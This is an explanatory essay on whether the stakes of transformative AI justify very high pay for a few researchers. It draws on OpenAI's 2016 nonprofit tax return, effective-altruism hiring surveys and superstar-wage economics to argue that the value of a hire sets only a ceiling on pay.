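# Does the importance of transformative AI justify very high pay for a few researchers?

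## The question, and the nonprofit payroll that raised it

A few researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) earn many times what their colleagues earn, and people who fund or study AI disagree about whether an employer with public aims should pay that much. Some people expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. They argue that a few unusually capable researchers could affect how well it turns out, so an employer who cares about the result should pay what those researchers cost, even if the employer is a charity. Others reply that such pay strains budgets, reduces donors' trust and uses money that would do more good elsewhere.

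Companies and charities set researchers' pay under different conditions. A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. When it offers someone $10 million, it spends its owners' money, and the owners bear the loss if the hire turns out badly. A charity has no owners and spends money from donors, who gave it for a public purpose and get no share of any gain. A company can also pay in equity, meaning shares or options to buy shares, which costs little cash today and may be worth a great deal later. A charity has no shares of its own to offer, so it mostly competes on salary. Most tax-exempt organisations in the United States must also name their best-paid people in a public yearly return, Form 990, while a private company can usually keep a researcher's pay confidential.

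### The 2016 payroll

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others launched OpenAI as a charity in December 2015. In its application for tax-exempt status, it stated that it did not plan to develop commercial products, according to The Himalayan Times. Few people noticed its first tax return until April 2018, when the New York Times reporter Cade Metz wrote about the salaries in it. OpenAI had paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016, according to Metz's *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations* (2018). Ian Goodfellow, who had invented a well-known technique for generating fake images, got more than $800,000 although he started only in March. Pieter Abbeel, a roboticist on leave from the University of California, Berkeley, got $425,000 for the months from June. All three figures included signing bonuses. OpenAI had 52 employees that year and spent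 about $11 million, more than $7 million of it on salaries and benefits.

The return, which anyone can read at ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, shows that Sutskever's pay was 17% of OpenAI's spending in 2016 and that the three men together received 28%. Greg Brockman, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, earned $175,000.

OpenAI's founders had planned much more modest pay. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages released through a lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts, includes a draft of their launch announcement with the line "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". The standard offer in November 2015 was a salary of $175,000, plus a small stake in each group of startups backed by Y Combinator, the investment firm that Altman ran. The stake was a substitute for equity in OpenAI, which, as a nonprofit, had no shares to give.

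On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the whole team, and OpenAI raised each founding member's salary by $100,000. In February 2016, Brockman sent Musk a list of what rivals paid. Facebook was paying one candidate $800,000 a year and had verbally offered another about $1.25 million. Google was paying Goodfellow $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock. Brockman asked whether to keep the flat salary scale. Musk, one of the main donors, replied, "Whatever it takes to bring on ace talent is fine by me."

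Brockman had meant to give Goodfellow the founding team's terms, $275,000 plus Y Combinator stock. The tax return lists $808,243 for ten months or less. His full-year package at Google was $765,000, but Google may have raised its bid in the meantime, so he didn't necessarily gain by moving. Most of what Google paid him was stock, and a charity that wants to match stock has to pay cash, which can make its payroll look extravagant.

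Sutskever's case looks different, at least by his own account. "I turned down offers for multiple times the dollar amount I accepted at OpenAI," he told Metz, adding that others had done the same. Private records give this some support. In a February 2016 email, long before anyone had a public story to defend, Brockman worried about what would happen if Google started "throwing around the numbers they threw at Ilya". According to a note from August 2017, Brockman also remarked that Sutskever had in effect contributed millions by giving up his earning potential at Google, though the founders were then haggling over shares in a planned company, and past sacrifices were useful to cite. OpenAI probably paid Sutskever less than the market would have, but a tax return can't show whether he would have come for half as much.

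Other researchers also took less. Brockman approached ten leading researchers with offers at a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). The mission saved OpenAI a lot of money in recruiting, but it was less effective at keeping people. Goodfellow went back to Google after 11 months. Abbeel and two colleagues left to found a robotics company, and Andrej Karpathy, another early researcher, left to run AI at Musk's company Tesla.

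Reactions in 2018 were mixed, and milder than one might expect. MIT Technology Review's *AI experts' salaries are topping $1 million* advised employers to put the "lion's share" of their budget into wages. Chris Nicholson, who ran the AI startup Skymind, told Metz that an employer who hires a star is also hiring everyone the star attracts, and paying for the publicity. In *AI Researchers Are Making More Than $1 Million, Even at a Nonprofit*, a discussion thread on the technology news site Slashdot, one reader pointed out that salaries are not profits and that the head of a nonprofit hospital may well earn seven figures. Another thought the salaries "way too high" and blamed employers' narrow idea of who was qualified. Someone brought up starving children, and someone else answered that paying a researcher in San Francisco well doesn't make anyone starve. Anonymous comments are poor evidence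 of what the public thought, and even poorer evidence of what donors thought. The donors who mattered most here were few and rich, and at least one of them had asked for the salaries to go up. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others in its years as a nonprofit.

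### Why OpenAI became a company

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company, OpenAI LP, under the charity's control, and moved most of its staff there. Investors and employees could hold equity with capped returns. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps would go to the charity. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) said that it would need billions of dollars for computing power, "attracting and retaining talented people" and AI supercomputers, and that the new structure would let it offer "startup-like equity".

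Hiring was one of the stated reasons for the change, but most of the evidence suggests it mattered less than computing power. OpenAI (2024) attributed the change to the need for billions of dollars of computing. OpenAI published that history while fighting Musk's lawsuit over the change, so it had good reason to present the decision as forced. But the emails it reproduced were written at the time and support the same explanation. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, to 5,000. He estimated that they would cost up to $12 million to buy and another $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year, with exponential growth after that. OpenAI's total spending in 2016 had been $11.2 million.

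The tax returns also indicate that payroll was not what made the charity unsustainable. Salaries, excluding benefits, made up 59% of OpenAI's spending in 2016, 51% in 2017 and 26% in 2018. From 2016 to 2018, salaries roughly doubled, to $13.2 million, while all other spending grew more than eightfold, to $38.4 million.

Pay was a problem, though. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk, "We lose people on comp currently, but pretty much only on comp." The idea of giving researchers a financial upside is also older than the worry about computing costs. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman proposed to Musk a nonprofit whose staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works", nearly the phrase that OpenAI used four years later. The charity lacked a way to ask for large sums. In his 2018 email, Brockman reported an appetite for donations among the people he had talked to, and a "very large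 appetite" for investments. Sutskever made the same point in a talk, Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023). He said a pure nonprofit would in some sense have been preferable, but data centres cost too much, and it is much harder to persuade people to hand over money they will never see again.

This limits what other charities can learn from the case. OpenAI wanted to build the largest models, and a charity with that aim would have run out of money whatever it paid Sutskever. A charity that studies AI safety or advises governments needs far fewer chips. Its main cost is people, so it has to decide whether high pay is justified even when computing is affordable.

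A reorganisation in October 2025 removed the ceilings. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders hold ordinary stock, and the charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and held a 26% stake at the time of the reorganisation, then worth about $130 billion. OpenAI again gave raising capital and attracting talent as reasons. In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's suit over the move away from the original nonprofit (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

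### What the tax form stopped showing

Sutskever's reported pay fell quickly after 2016. The charity paid him $748,908 in 2017 and $175,000 in 2018, according to ProPublica's copies of its tax returns. The drop suggests that much of the $1.9 million he received in 2016 was a one-off signing bonus. He averaged about $940,000 a year over the three years. From 2019, nearly all his reported pay came from organisations related to the charity. It was between $263,000 and $313,000 a year until 2023, and $108,149 in 2024, the year he left.

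The form leaves out any equity OpenAI's officers received, as Biz Carson and Rachel Metz of Bloomberg pointed out in *OpenAI CEO received $76,001 in pay last year, filing shows* (2024), so a reader of those forms alone would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had become thrifty. In May 2026 Sutskever testified in the Musk trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, some 3,700 times the salary that had drawn attention, according to Reuters' *Former OpenAI executive Sutskever discloses nearly $7 billion stake in AI firm* (2026). Brockman, who was paid $175,000 in 2016, put his own stake at almost $30 billion, and Musk's lawyer asked why he had not given most of it to the charity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

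These stakes are founders' shares in a company that became enormously valuable. They aren't the price of the two men's work, since nobody in 2019 agreed to pay anyone $7 billion. Still, they show how comparisons between charities and companies can mislead. The pay a charity reports on Form 990 is close to all the pay it gives, while at a frontier lab salary may be a tiny fraction of the total.

### What AI researchers earn in 2026

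The sums have also grown a lot since 2016. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives rough figures for annual pay, from about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher to more than $30 million for a superstar. The top figure is based on news reports, and some reports give higher figures, such as the $100 million packages that Meta allegedly offered. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (2026) has firmer figures, but only up to 2021 and only for researchers who publish. For that paper, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census earnings records.

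| Who | Annual pay | Where the figure comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Postdoctoral researcher | about $50,000 | Epoch AI, from US science-agency data |
| Top 1% of AI researchers in universities | $392,000 | Akcigit and colleagues, for 2021, in 2015 dollars |
| Researcher at a frontier lab | about $1 million | Epoch AI, from a pay-comparison site's figures for OpenAI |
| Top 1% of publishing AI researchers in industry | $1.94 million | Akcigit and colleagues, for 2021, in 2015 dollars |
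| Superstar at a frontier lab | over $30 million | Epoch AI, from news reports |

The salary that surprised newspaper readers in 2018 is less than twice Epoch AI's figure for a fairly ordinary researcher at a frontier lab today, before adjusting for inflation. A charity hiring someone from the bottom row would have to spend several times OpenAI's entire 2016 budget every year, or persuade that person to take an enormous pay cut.

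Whether it should try depends on three things that arguments about AI pay tend to conflate. The first is what the researcher's work is worth to the world, not just to the employer, compared with what would have happened without the hire. The second is what the charity must pay to get that work, which may be far less. The third is what else the money could have done. Even if Sutskever's first year at OpenAI was worth $100 million to humanity, that alone would not show that $1.9 million was the right salary. If he would have come for $500,000, the charity spent $1.4 million more than it needed to, enough to hire eight more people at the $175,000 it was offering its first recruits.

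## From high stakes to a high salary: the argument step by step

The argument for very high pay starts from how much depends on AI and ends with a salary. It needs four premises to get there:

1. A good outcome from transformative AI is worth some large amount, V, more than a bad one.
2. Hiring this researcher instead of the next-best candidate raises the chance of the good outcome by Δp ("delta p", a change in probability).
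3. The researcher will take the job at the high salary and would refuse it for much less.
4. No other use of the same money would do more good.

If all four premises are true, the employer should pay the high salary. Defenders nearly always state the first premise, often at length. They tend to state the second loosely, saying that the researcher is brilliant or the work is vital, and they forget that even a brilliant researcher adds little if the next-best candidate is almost as good.

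The third premise, that higher pay will secure the talent, often goes unstated. Musk assumed it when he told Brockman to pay whatever it took, although most of OpenAI's first recruits had come for much less than rivals would have paid. The fourth is the easiest to overlook, because an employer in a negotiation has a real candidate to think about and rarely has a list of what else the money could buy.

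### An example with numbers

Suppose that V is $10 trillion. That is less than a tenth of what the world economy produces in a year, so it's a cautious figure for a technology on the scale of the industrial revolution. Suppose also that the hire raises the chance of a good outcome by 1 in 100,000. The hire's expected value is then $100 million. On the first two premises alone, a charity that hired this researcher for $50 million would get twice what it paid in expected value.

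Now suppose the charity could also fund a team of junior researchers to work on the same problem, and that each $1 million spent this way raises the chance of a good outcome by 1 in 500,000. The star raises it by five times as much, so the charity could achieve the same progress by spending $5 million on the team. It should therefore pay the star no more than $5 million. If it paid $50 million, it would give up ten times as much progress as it gained.

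In general, let r be the rise in the chance of a good outcome from each dollar spent in the best other way, and let w be the researcher's pay. The hire produces V × Δp of value. The same money spent elsewhere would produce V × r × w. The hire is worth making if

V × Δp ≥ V × r × w, which simplifies to w ≤ Δp / r.

V cancels out, so the limit on pay doesn't depend on what the outcome is worth. In the example, Δp is 1 in 100,000 and r is 1 in 500 billion per dollar, and dividing Δp by r gives $5 million. (Strictly, this is the limit on how much more the star can cost than the next-best candidate, who would also draw a salary, but at these sums the difference is small.) If the money would have gone to AI anyway, someone who becomes convinced that AI matters ten times more than they had thought has no reason, from that alone, to offer a researcher more, because the junior team's work has also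 become ten times more important.

V doesn't cancel when the money would otherwise go to a different cause, such as malaria prevention, whose value has nothing to do with AI. Suppose the other cause does $10 worth of good for each dollar. The table uses the same Δp and r as before and changes only the stakes.

| V | Value of the hire | Most worth paying, if the money would otherwise go to AI | Most worth paying, if it would otherwise go to the other cause |
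| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 trillion | $10 million | $5 million | $1 million |
| $10 trillion | $100 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| $100 trillion | $1 billion | $5 million | $100 million |

For a donor who can fund anything, a hire has to beat both alternatives, so the ceiling on pay is the lower of the last two figures. That ceiling rises with the stakes until V reaches $5 trillion and then stays at $5 million. Beyond that point, the best alternative is other AI work, so higher stakes are a reason to move money into AI but not to pay any one person more.

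The answer depends heavily on r, and the example's value for it is invented. For comparison, the forum post *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not...* collects the standards that people use to decide whether a project against existential risk (the risk of human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) is worth funding. The median standard was a cut in risk of 2.17 × 10⁻¹³ per dollar, or about 1 in 4.6 million for each $1 million. That is roughly a ninth of what money achieves in the example, and using it in the example would raise the ceiling from $5 million to about $46 million. But the median is a minimum for funding, so the best projects should do better, and it covers existential risks in general.

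By the same standard, a reduction in risk of 0.01 percentage points would be worth about $460 million. Another forum thread, *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01...*, asked people how much they would pay for such a reduction. One participant ended up more curious about how people chose their numbers than about the numbers themselves, which seems the right reaction.

Higher stakes can still raise pay indirectly, by attracting donors. As donors fund the best opportunities, the next million achieves less, so r falls and the ceiling on pay rises. Something like this happened in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers and has funded a lot of AI safety work.

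Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, estimated in *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) that donors had committed about $46 billion to the movement's causes. The sum had grown by about 37% a year since 2015, faster than the number of people involved. Todd also estimated that finding one more person to lead research, run big projects or assess grants was typically as valuable as finding a donor who would give more than $3 million a year, and often more than $10 million. For people in junior and supporting roles, the figure was $400,000 to $4 million a year.

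Todd warned that the numbers were extremely rough and mostly off the top of his head. They also depended on the $46 billion, more than a third of which belonged to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed the next year. With that money gone, each remaining dollar could do more, so the most worth paying for any given person fell, even though their ability hadn't changed.

### Why a hire's value is not a salary

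Suppose the lowest pay the researcher in the example would accept, their reservation wage, is $400,000. A charity that offers $5 million gets the same work from the same person. The other $4.6 million, spent on the junior team, would have raised the chance of a good outcome by about 1 in 109,000, nearly as much as the hire does. Paying the full $5 million gives the researcher the entire gain from the hire and leaves the charity no better off than without the researcher. If the researcher's reservation wage were $6 million, the charity should not hire them, however much depends on AI.

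So the value of the work sets a ceiling on pay and the reservation wage sets a floor. Where pay falls between them depends on bargaining and on what other employers offer. The charity usually doesn't know the candidate's reservation wage, and candidates have a reason to overstate it. A rival's offer is some evidence, but people who care about the charity's aims may accept much less, as Sutskever said he had.

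The gap between worth and wage also exists outside AI. Adam Smith pointed out in 1776 that water, which nobody can live without, costs almost nothing, while diamonds, which have few uses, cost a great deal. Economists later explained this by looking at the value of one more unit instead of the whole supply. People who already have plenty of water will pay little for another litre, but diamonds are scarce enough that another one still sells for a high price.

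Nurses, like water, are essential, but a hospital only has to pay enough to recruit and keep one more. A scientist who develops a vaccine is far harder to replace and may save a million lives. The scientist still earns far less than those lives are worth, because no employer can collect that value and use it to bid for the scientist. The current employer only has to pay enough to stop the scientist from leaving. A wage can therefore be far below the value of the work because replacements are easy to find or because rival employers can't profit from most of the benefit. The second reason matters more for an AI safety researcher if the benefits of safety go to everyone.

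Charities have the same gap. GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the best, had about 25 employees and directed around $100 million a year to them, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019). That is $4 million per employee, at a typical salary of less than $100,000. 80,000 Hours used this example to show that very high values for a hire aren't absurd, since someone who improved GiveWell's recommendations by a few percent could be worth millions over three years. But the $4 million is an average. If one employee left, the others would still make recommendations, so the amount GiveWell directs each year might fall by much less than $4 million, or by more if the employee was exceptional.

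The same article calculates what a hire adds as the extra good the organisation does, minus the salary, the managers' time and any other costs of hiring. If the organisation would otherwise have hired someone else, it should also subtract what that person would have added. 80,000 Hours illustrated this with three imaginary candidates who would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 of value a year, each of whom would take $100,000 of a manager's time. After that cost, they add $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The first produces only 36% more than the second but adds five times as much.

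80,000 Hours offered the example as one reason why an organisation might value a particular hire so highly. The gap between the two candidates is $40,000 a year, both before and after subtracting the manager's time, so the employer should pay at most that much extra to get the first candidate. The example doesn't justify paying the first candidate five times the second's salary. The gap would widen if the better candidate also needed less supervision, which 80,000 Hours thought likely for the best hires.

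### Small chances of enormous gains

A common objection is that this reasoning can justify anything, because if V is large enough, even a tiny Δp gives a huge product. Someone could claim that the future is worth a billion billion dollars, that their work improves its prospects by one in a billion, and that they are therefore worth $1 billion. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger persuades a victim to hand over a wallet by promising an enormous reward that has a tiny chance of being real.

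There is a good reply when the money would go to the same cause anyway. V has dropped out of the comparison, so the claimant gains nothing by exaggerating it. With the example's value for r, a researcher who improves the odds by one in a billion is worth at most $500. A chance of 1 in 100,000 is also not outlandish to act on. People wear a seat belt for a short drive, when the chance that it will save their life is far smaller.

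The reply doesn't work when AI competes with other causes, because V is then still in the formula, and nobody knows how big it is. *Thresholds 1*, a post about how to choose charities that aim to protect the long-run future, gives six estimates of how many beings would be lost to an extinction this century, and they vary enormously depending on which beings count. The post therefore sets a threshold for how much a very good charity should spend to reduce existential risk by a given amount. Donors can use the threshold to compare such charities with one another, but not to decide how much money should go to them instead of to malaria nets.

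Some philosophers think that the usual values of V are far too high. Riley Harris's *Summary: High risk, low reward* reports David Thorstad's argument that if existential risks are severe, reducing them is important but not overwhelmingly so. Simple arithmetic makes this counterintuitive claim plausible. Suppose that every century brings a one in five chance of extinction. Humanity will survive four more centuries on average. Eliminating this century's risk raises the average to five, a gain of one century. The gain would be the same if the risk were 1% or 50% per century. Saving the world now is worth an astronomical amount only if the risk later falls and stays low. Someone who expects this can keep a very large V, but has to defend the expectation.

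Measuring Δp is a more practical problem, and it affects every version of the argument. Nobody can observe a change of 1 in 100,000 in how AI turns out, so an employer has to estimate it by multiplying guesses. It might guess a 1 in 10 chance that its line of research matters, a 1 in 100 chance that this researcher succeeds where the runner-up would have failed, and a 1 in 100 chance that success changes the outcome. If each guess is twice too high, Δp is eight times too high, and correcting it lowers the ceiling from $5 million to $625,000.

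The employer's estimate for the candidate it chooses is also probably too high. An employer that compares many candidates picks the one with the highest estimate, and an estimate that is too high by chance is more likely to be the highest. Some errors cancel, because an employer that is too optimistic about its whole field will overrate both the star and the junior team, and the ratio between them may still be about right.

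### What leaders said their staff were worth

80,000 Hours tried to estimate the value of a hire in money by surveying people who run organisations in the effective altruism movement, 38 in 2017 and 37 in 2018, mostly at an annual gathering of leaders. They worked at research institutes, charities and grant-makers, including groups that study AI risk. In 2018, according to *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), 80,000 Hours asked leaders to think of a typical recent hire and name the sum that, if they got it today, would exactly make up for the hire having to "stop working for you or anyone" for three years. The 2017 question was almost the same, but asked about the person not having been available for a further three years.

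| Type of hire | Year | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senior | 2017 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $19,000,000 |
| Senior | 2018 | $380,000 | $3,000,000 | $20,000,000 |
| Junior | 2017 | $30,000 | $250,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Junior | 2018 | $60,000 | $450,000 | $3,210,000 |

Between 23 and 27 leaders answered each question. The means were much higher than the medians. In 2018 the mean for a senior hire was $7.4 million, and a third of respondents named $10 million or more. That year, the answers at the 90th percentile were more than 50 times those at the 10th for both senior and junior hires. In 2017 a single answer raised the mean for senior hires from $3.6 million to $7.6 million, according to 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017).

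Few of these people were star researchers. The senior jobs were typically director of operations, director of research or chief executive, and the junior ones included events organiser, administrator and web developer. If the figures are taken literally, the typical leader would have turned down $150,000 a year to keep a junior employee.

In 2018, 80,000 Hours asked a question closer to AI pay. It asked how much Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, should be willing to pay to add someone to the community who could get a job in technical AI safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were $350,000 and $8.2 million. These amounts cover a whole career, because the question was about a person who would not otherwise have been in the community. Over 20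 years, the median comes to $125,000 a year before discounting.

Readers soon asked why, if a junior hire was worth $450,000, these organisations were hiring so slowly and turning away people who looked qualified. 80,000 Hours replied in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on...* (2018) that the survey question was about people who had already been found, trained and trusted. Someone new would take up senior staff's time and might not work out, and organisations with fewer than 30 employees could absorb only a few people a year. In the comments, the person who wrote the question called its framing "probably a mistake", because most readers hadn't realised how much the value of a past hire differs from that of a future one.

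The other explanations concern the money. Each answer, like the ceiling on pay in the example, is the good that the employee does divided by the good that an extra dollar does. A leader may therefore name a huge sum because the employee is superb, or because the organisation already has all the money it can use. The second explanation has some support. In 2018, on a scale from 0 to 4, the leaders rated themselves 2.8 for how much a shortage of talent held them back and 1.5 for a shortage of funds. They could have considered what the money would do at another charity that needed it more, but 80,000 Hours suspected that they often didn't. If an answer is high only because the organisation has plenty of money, it gives an outside donor no reason to support a high salary, since the donor can give the money to anyone.

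80,000 Hours trusted its survey's figures less as time went on. In 2018 it said that it had little confidence in them, partly because it hadn't got respondents to consider what else the donors' money could do, which is the issue in the fourth premise. It concluded that the figures were higher than what a funder should pay to enable a hire. In 2019 it added that most respondents had probably thought for only a couple of minutes, that leaders might want to make their staff look valuable, and that losing a colleague is easier to picture than everything a million dollars could buy. It also listed biases in the other direction. A leader who names a high figure risks discouraging donors, and may forget that today's junior employee could be running a team in five years. On balance it thought that mistakes had probably pushed the figures up.

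Even an accurate answer would be well above the employee's salary, just as a nurse's work is worth more than the nurse's wage. The leaders were describing a ceiling on pay, and their staff had agreed to work for much less. When 80,000 Hours asked leaders in 2017 what they might do if they spent more money on attracting people, several were wary of raising salaries. Some expected existing staff to resent a better-paid newcomer unless they got a raise too. If an employer gives everyone a raise to hire one person, all of those raises are part of the cost of that hire, so a $5 million ceiling leaves less for the newcomer's own pay.

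A later survey asked the question that the argument needs answered. The *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, run by the research group Rethink Priorities with 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, asked 25 people at a meeting of the effective altruism movement's decision-makers how much money would make them indifferent between hiring their first-choice and second-choice candidates. It then asked how much would make up for leaving the job empty.

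| Mean answer, 2024 | Junior hire | Senior hire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First choice instead of second choice | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| First choice instead of nobody | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |

For both kinds of job, accounting for the runner-up removes about two-thirds of the first choice's value. Rethink Priorities gave similar reasons for the gap between these sums and the earlier ones. The old question concerned losing an existing employee for three years, during which the person could not work for anyone, and it made no allowance for a replacement. The new answers are also imprecise, because respondents found the questions hard and a few very high answers pull up the means.

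Taken at face value, though, they allow a rough estimate of how much more a charity should pay for its favourite candidate. If a senior hire stays for three years, $455,278 is about $150,000 a year more than the second choice would have cost. That could double a salary at an ordinary charity, but it wouldn't come close to matching an offer from a frontier lab. Matching one would be justified only if the candidate were much further ahead of the runner-up than these leaders' typical senior hire.

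## Why a slightly better researcher can be paid many times more

By Epoch AI's rough figures, a superstar at a frontier lab earns about 30 times as much as a colleague with a more ordinary research job. In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why small differences in ability produce very large differences in pay in some markets, which is known as the superstar effect. The pay gap therefore doesn't show that the superstar is 30 times as good, or that even a huge salary would be a bargain for a charity.

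A slightly better researcher can be paid many times more only if one person's work can reach a very large market and buyers cannot make up for lower quality with greater quantity.

Plumbers meet neither condition. They can fix only one sink at a time, and a customer who can't get the best plumber can pay a slower one for a longer visit. A plumber who works 10% faster can therefore charge about 10% more per hour. Singers meet both conditions, because one recording can reach any number of listeners, and hearing two decent songs doesn't make up for missing a favourite. Epoch AI estimates that Taylor Swift earned $60 million to $70 million from Spotify in 2025. It estimates that other extremely popular singers, such as Ed Sheeran and Lana Del Rey, earned roughly $5 million to $25 million, though it's hard to believe that Swift is several times better than they are.

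Wages in other jobs fit the pattern. In official US figures, an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while the ratio for truck drivers is 1.4. But economists still disagree about Rosen's theory. Perri (2012), in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, points out that a few sellers can take most of a market's earnings without Rosen's conditions, and that small differences in quality may not lead to large differences in earnings. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, argues that stars need not be more talented than others, because people like to follow artists whom others follow, so luck can decide which of several equally good artists becomes famous.

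Epoch AI argues that AI researchers meet both of Rosen's conditions. A handful of models serve ChatGPT's almost one billion users, so one researcher's improvement can reach all of them at once. Hiring more researchers also can't easily make up for lacking a better one, because labs are short of computing power and can test only a few ideas at full scale. Epoch AI imagines a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets insights from three of them, and a "merely very good" researcher from two. Additional very good researchers end up with the same two insights.

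The example depends heavily on that last assumption. If each very good researcher learned from a random two of the ten experiments, two of them would together get 3.6 insights on average, more than the superstar. The example works better if the superstar's skill lies in choosing which experiments to run. The lab can run only ten experiments however many people it employs, so if ordinary choices produce two insights from ten experiments, adding people who make ordinary choices will still produce two. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* applies the same reasoning to AI systems that do research. If computing power for experiments is the bottleneck, a lab has no reason to run a digital researcher whose ideas are no better than its best human's.

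Even in this example, the superstar is 50% better, not 30 times better.

### How employers' size drives pay

Economists have calculated how differences in talent affect the pay of chief executives, which large US companies have to disclose. *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (Gabaix and Landier, 2008) models a market in which executives differ in talent, companies differ in size, and each company hires one executive.

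In the model, talent raises a company's value by a percentage, so it is worth more in dollars at a bigger company. Suppose one executive would add 0.1% more to any company's value than another. A company worth $100 billion would gain $100 million from hiring the better one, and a company worth $10 billion would gain $10 million. The larger company can outbid the smaller one, so the best executive goes to the largest company, the second best to the second largest, and so on.

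The market settles when no company wants to swap its executive for the next one up or down. At that point, the extra pay for a slightly better executive equals the extra value:

extra pay = C × S × extra talent,

where S is the company's size and C measures how strongly talent affects its value. An executive's pay is the sum of all these small steps from the bottom of the ranking up to their place. To add them up, Gabaix and Landier used a statistical result about how far apart the most talented people in a large population tend to be. They arrived at

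w = D × S\*^(β/α) × S^(γ − β/α).

Here w is the executive's pay, S is the size of their company and S\* is the size of a reference company, the 250th largest. D depends on how much talent matters and how scarce it is. The exponents describe how unequal companies are in size (α), how talent is spread out at the top (β) and how an executive's effect grows with the size of the company (γ). US data suggested values of about 1 for α and γ and 2/3 for β, which gives

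w = D × S\*^(2/3) × S^(1/3).

A company eight times as large as another pays its executive twice as much. But if every company becomes eight times as large, pay rises eightfold, because rivals can also afford to bid more.

Gabaix and Landier then estimated that the 250th-largest company would gain 0.016% of its value if it could have the best executive in the economy for a year at no extra cost. Yet the best executive earned 530% more than the 250th.

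In 2003 the 250th-largest company was worth about $25 billion, so the 0.016% gain from hiring the best executive would have been about $4 million. A typical executive at a company that size earned $8.3 million the following year, and the best one would have cost about $44 million more, so the hire would not have been worthwhile. A company twenty times as large would have gained about $80 million, enough to justify the extra pay.

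Gabaix and Landier inferred the 0.016% from pay rather than measuring anyone's work. The estimate assumes that boards pay what talent is worth, and it covers only the differences that boards can see. They thought the true differences were surely greater. In *Studies of talent markets*, Terviö (2003) used a similar model and also found that bigger companies pay more mainly because of differences between the companies, not between their managers.

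The model's record on pay over time is mixed. Between 1980 and 2003, the value of large US companies and the pay of their executives both grew sixfold. The model also fit later data fairly well. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat report in *CEO Pay and Firm Size* that company values fell by 17% and pay by 28% in 2007–2009, then values rose by 19% and pay by 22% over the next two years. But executive pay hardly changed from 1936 to 1970, which the model can't explain without further assumptions.

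A star is also paid more than the star's own employer would lose by hiring the runner-up. Autor (2026) illustrates this in *Superstars and Mediocrities*, a lecture at MIT, by supposing that the best worker in an industry suddenly becomes the worst. Everyone else moves up one place, and each employer except the smallest ends up with someone slightly worse. Those small losses, only one of which falls on the star's own employer, add up across the industry to the fall in the former star's pay.

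### A researcher with $5 billion of computing

At an AI lab, most of the spending that talented researchers can make more productive is on computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. It attributes about a tenth of that to the final training runs of released models and the rest to experiments, basic research and similar work.

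Suppose one researcher directs all $5 billion and gets 1% more out of it than the runner-up would. To make the same progress with the runner-up, the lab would have to buy another $50 million of computing. So the researcher is worth up to $50 million a year more than the runner-up, and more if the lab can't get extra chips at the normal price.

The same 1% is worth far less at a smaller company. Epoch AI has published figures for Anthropic and for two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, though it calls the Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative.

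| Company and period | Computing for research and development | Value of using it 1% better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | $50 million |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $41 million |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $1.8 million |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $1.4 million |

The researcher's share of the $50 million depends on who else is bidding. If a rival has Anthropic's budget, it will offer up to $41 million more than it would pay the runner-up, and OpenAI has to beat that. If the runner-up earns $1 million, the slightly better researcher earns at least $42 million. If the only other bidder is the size of Z.ai, the same researcher might get less than $5 million.

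If one researcher directed a lab's whole research budget, an edge of about 0.6% over the runner-up would be enough to explain why the researcher earns $30 million and the runner-up earns $1 million. Nobody directs the whole budget alone, but a researcher who directs a tenth of it would need an edge of about 6%, which is still far less than a thirtyfold difference in ability.

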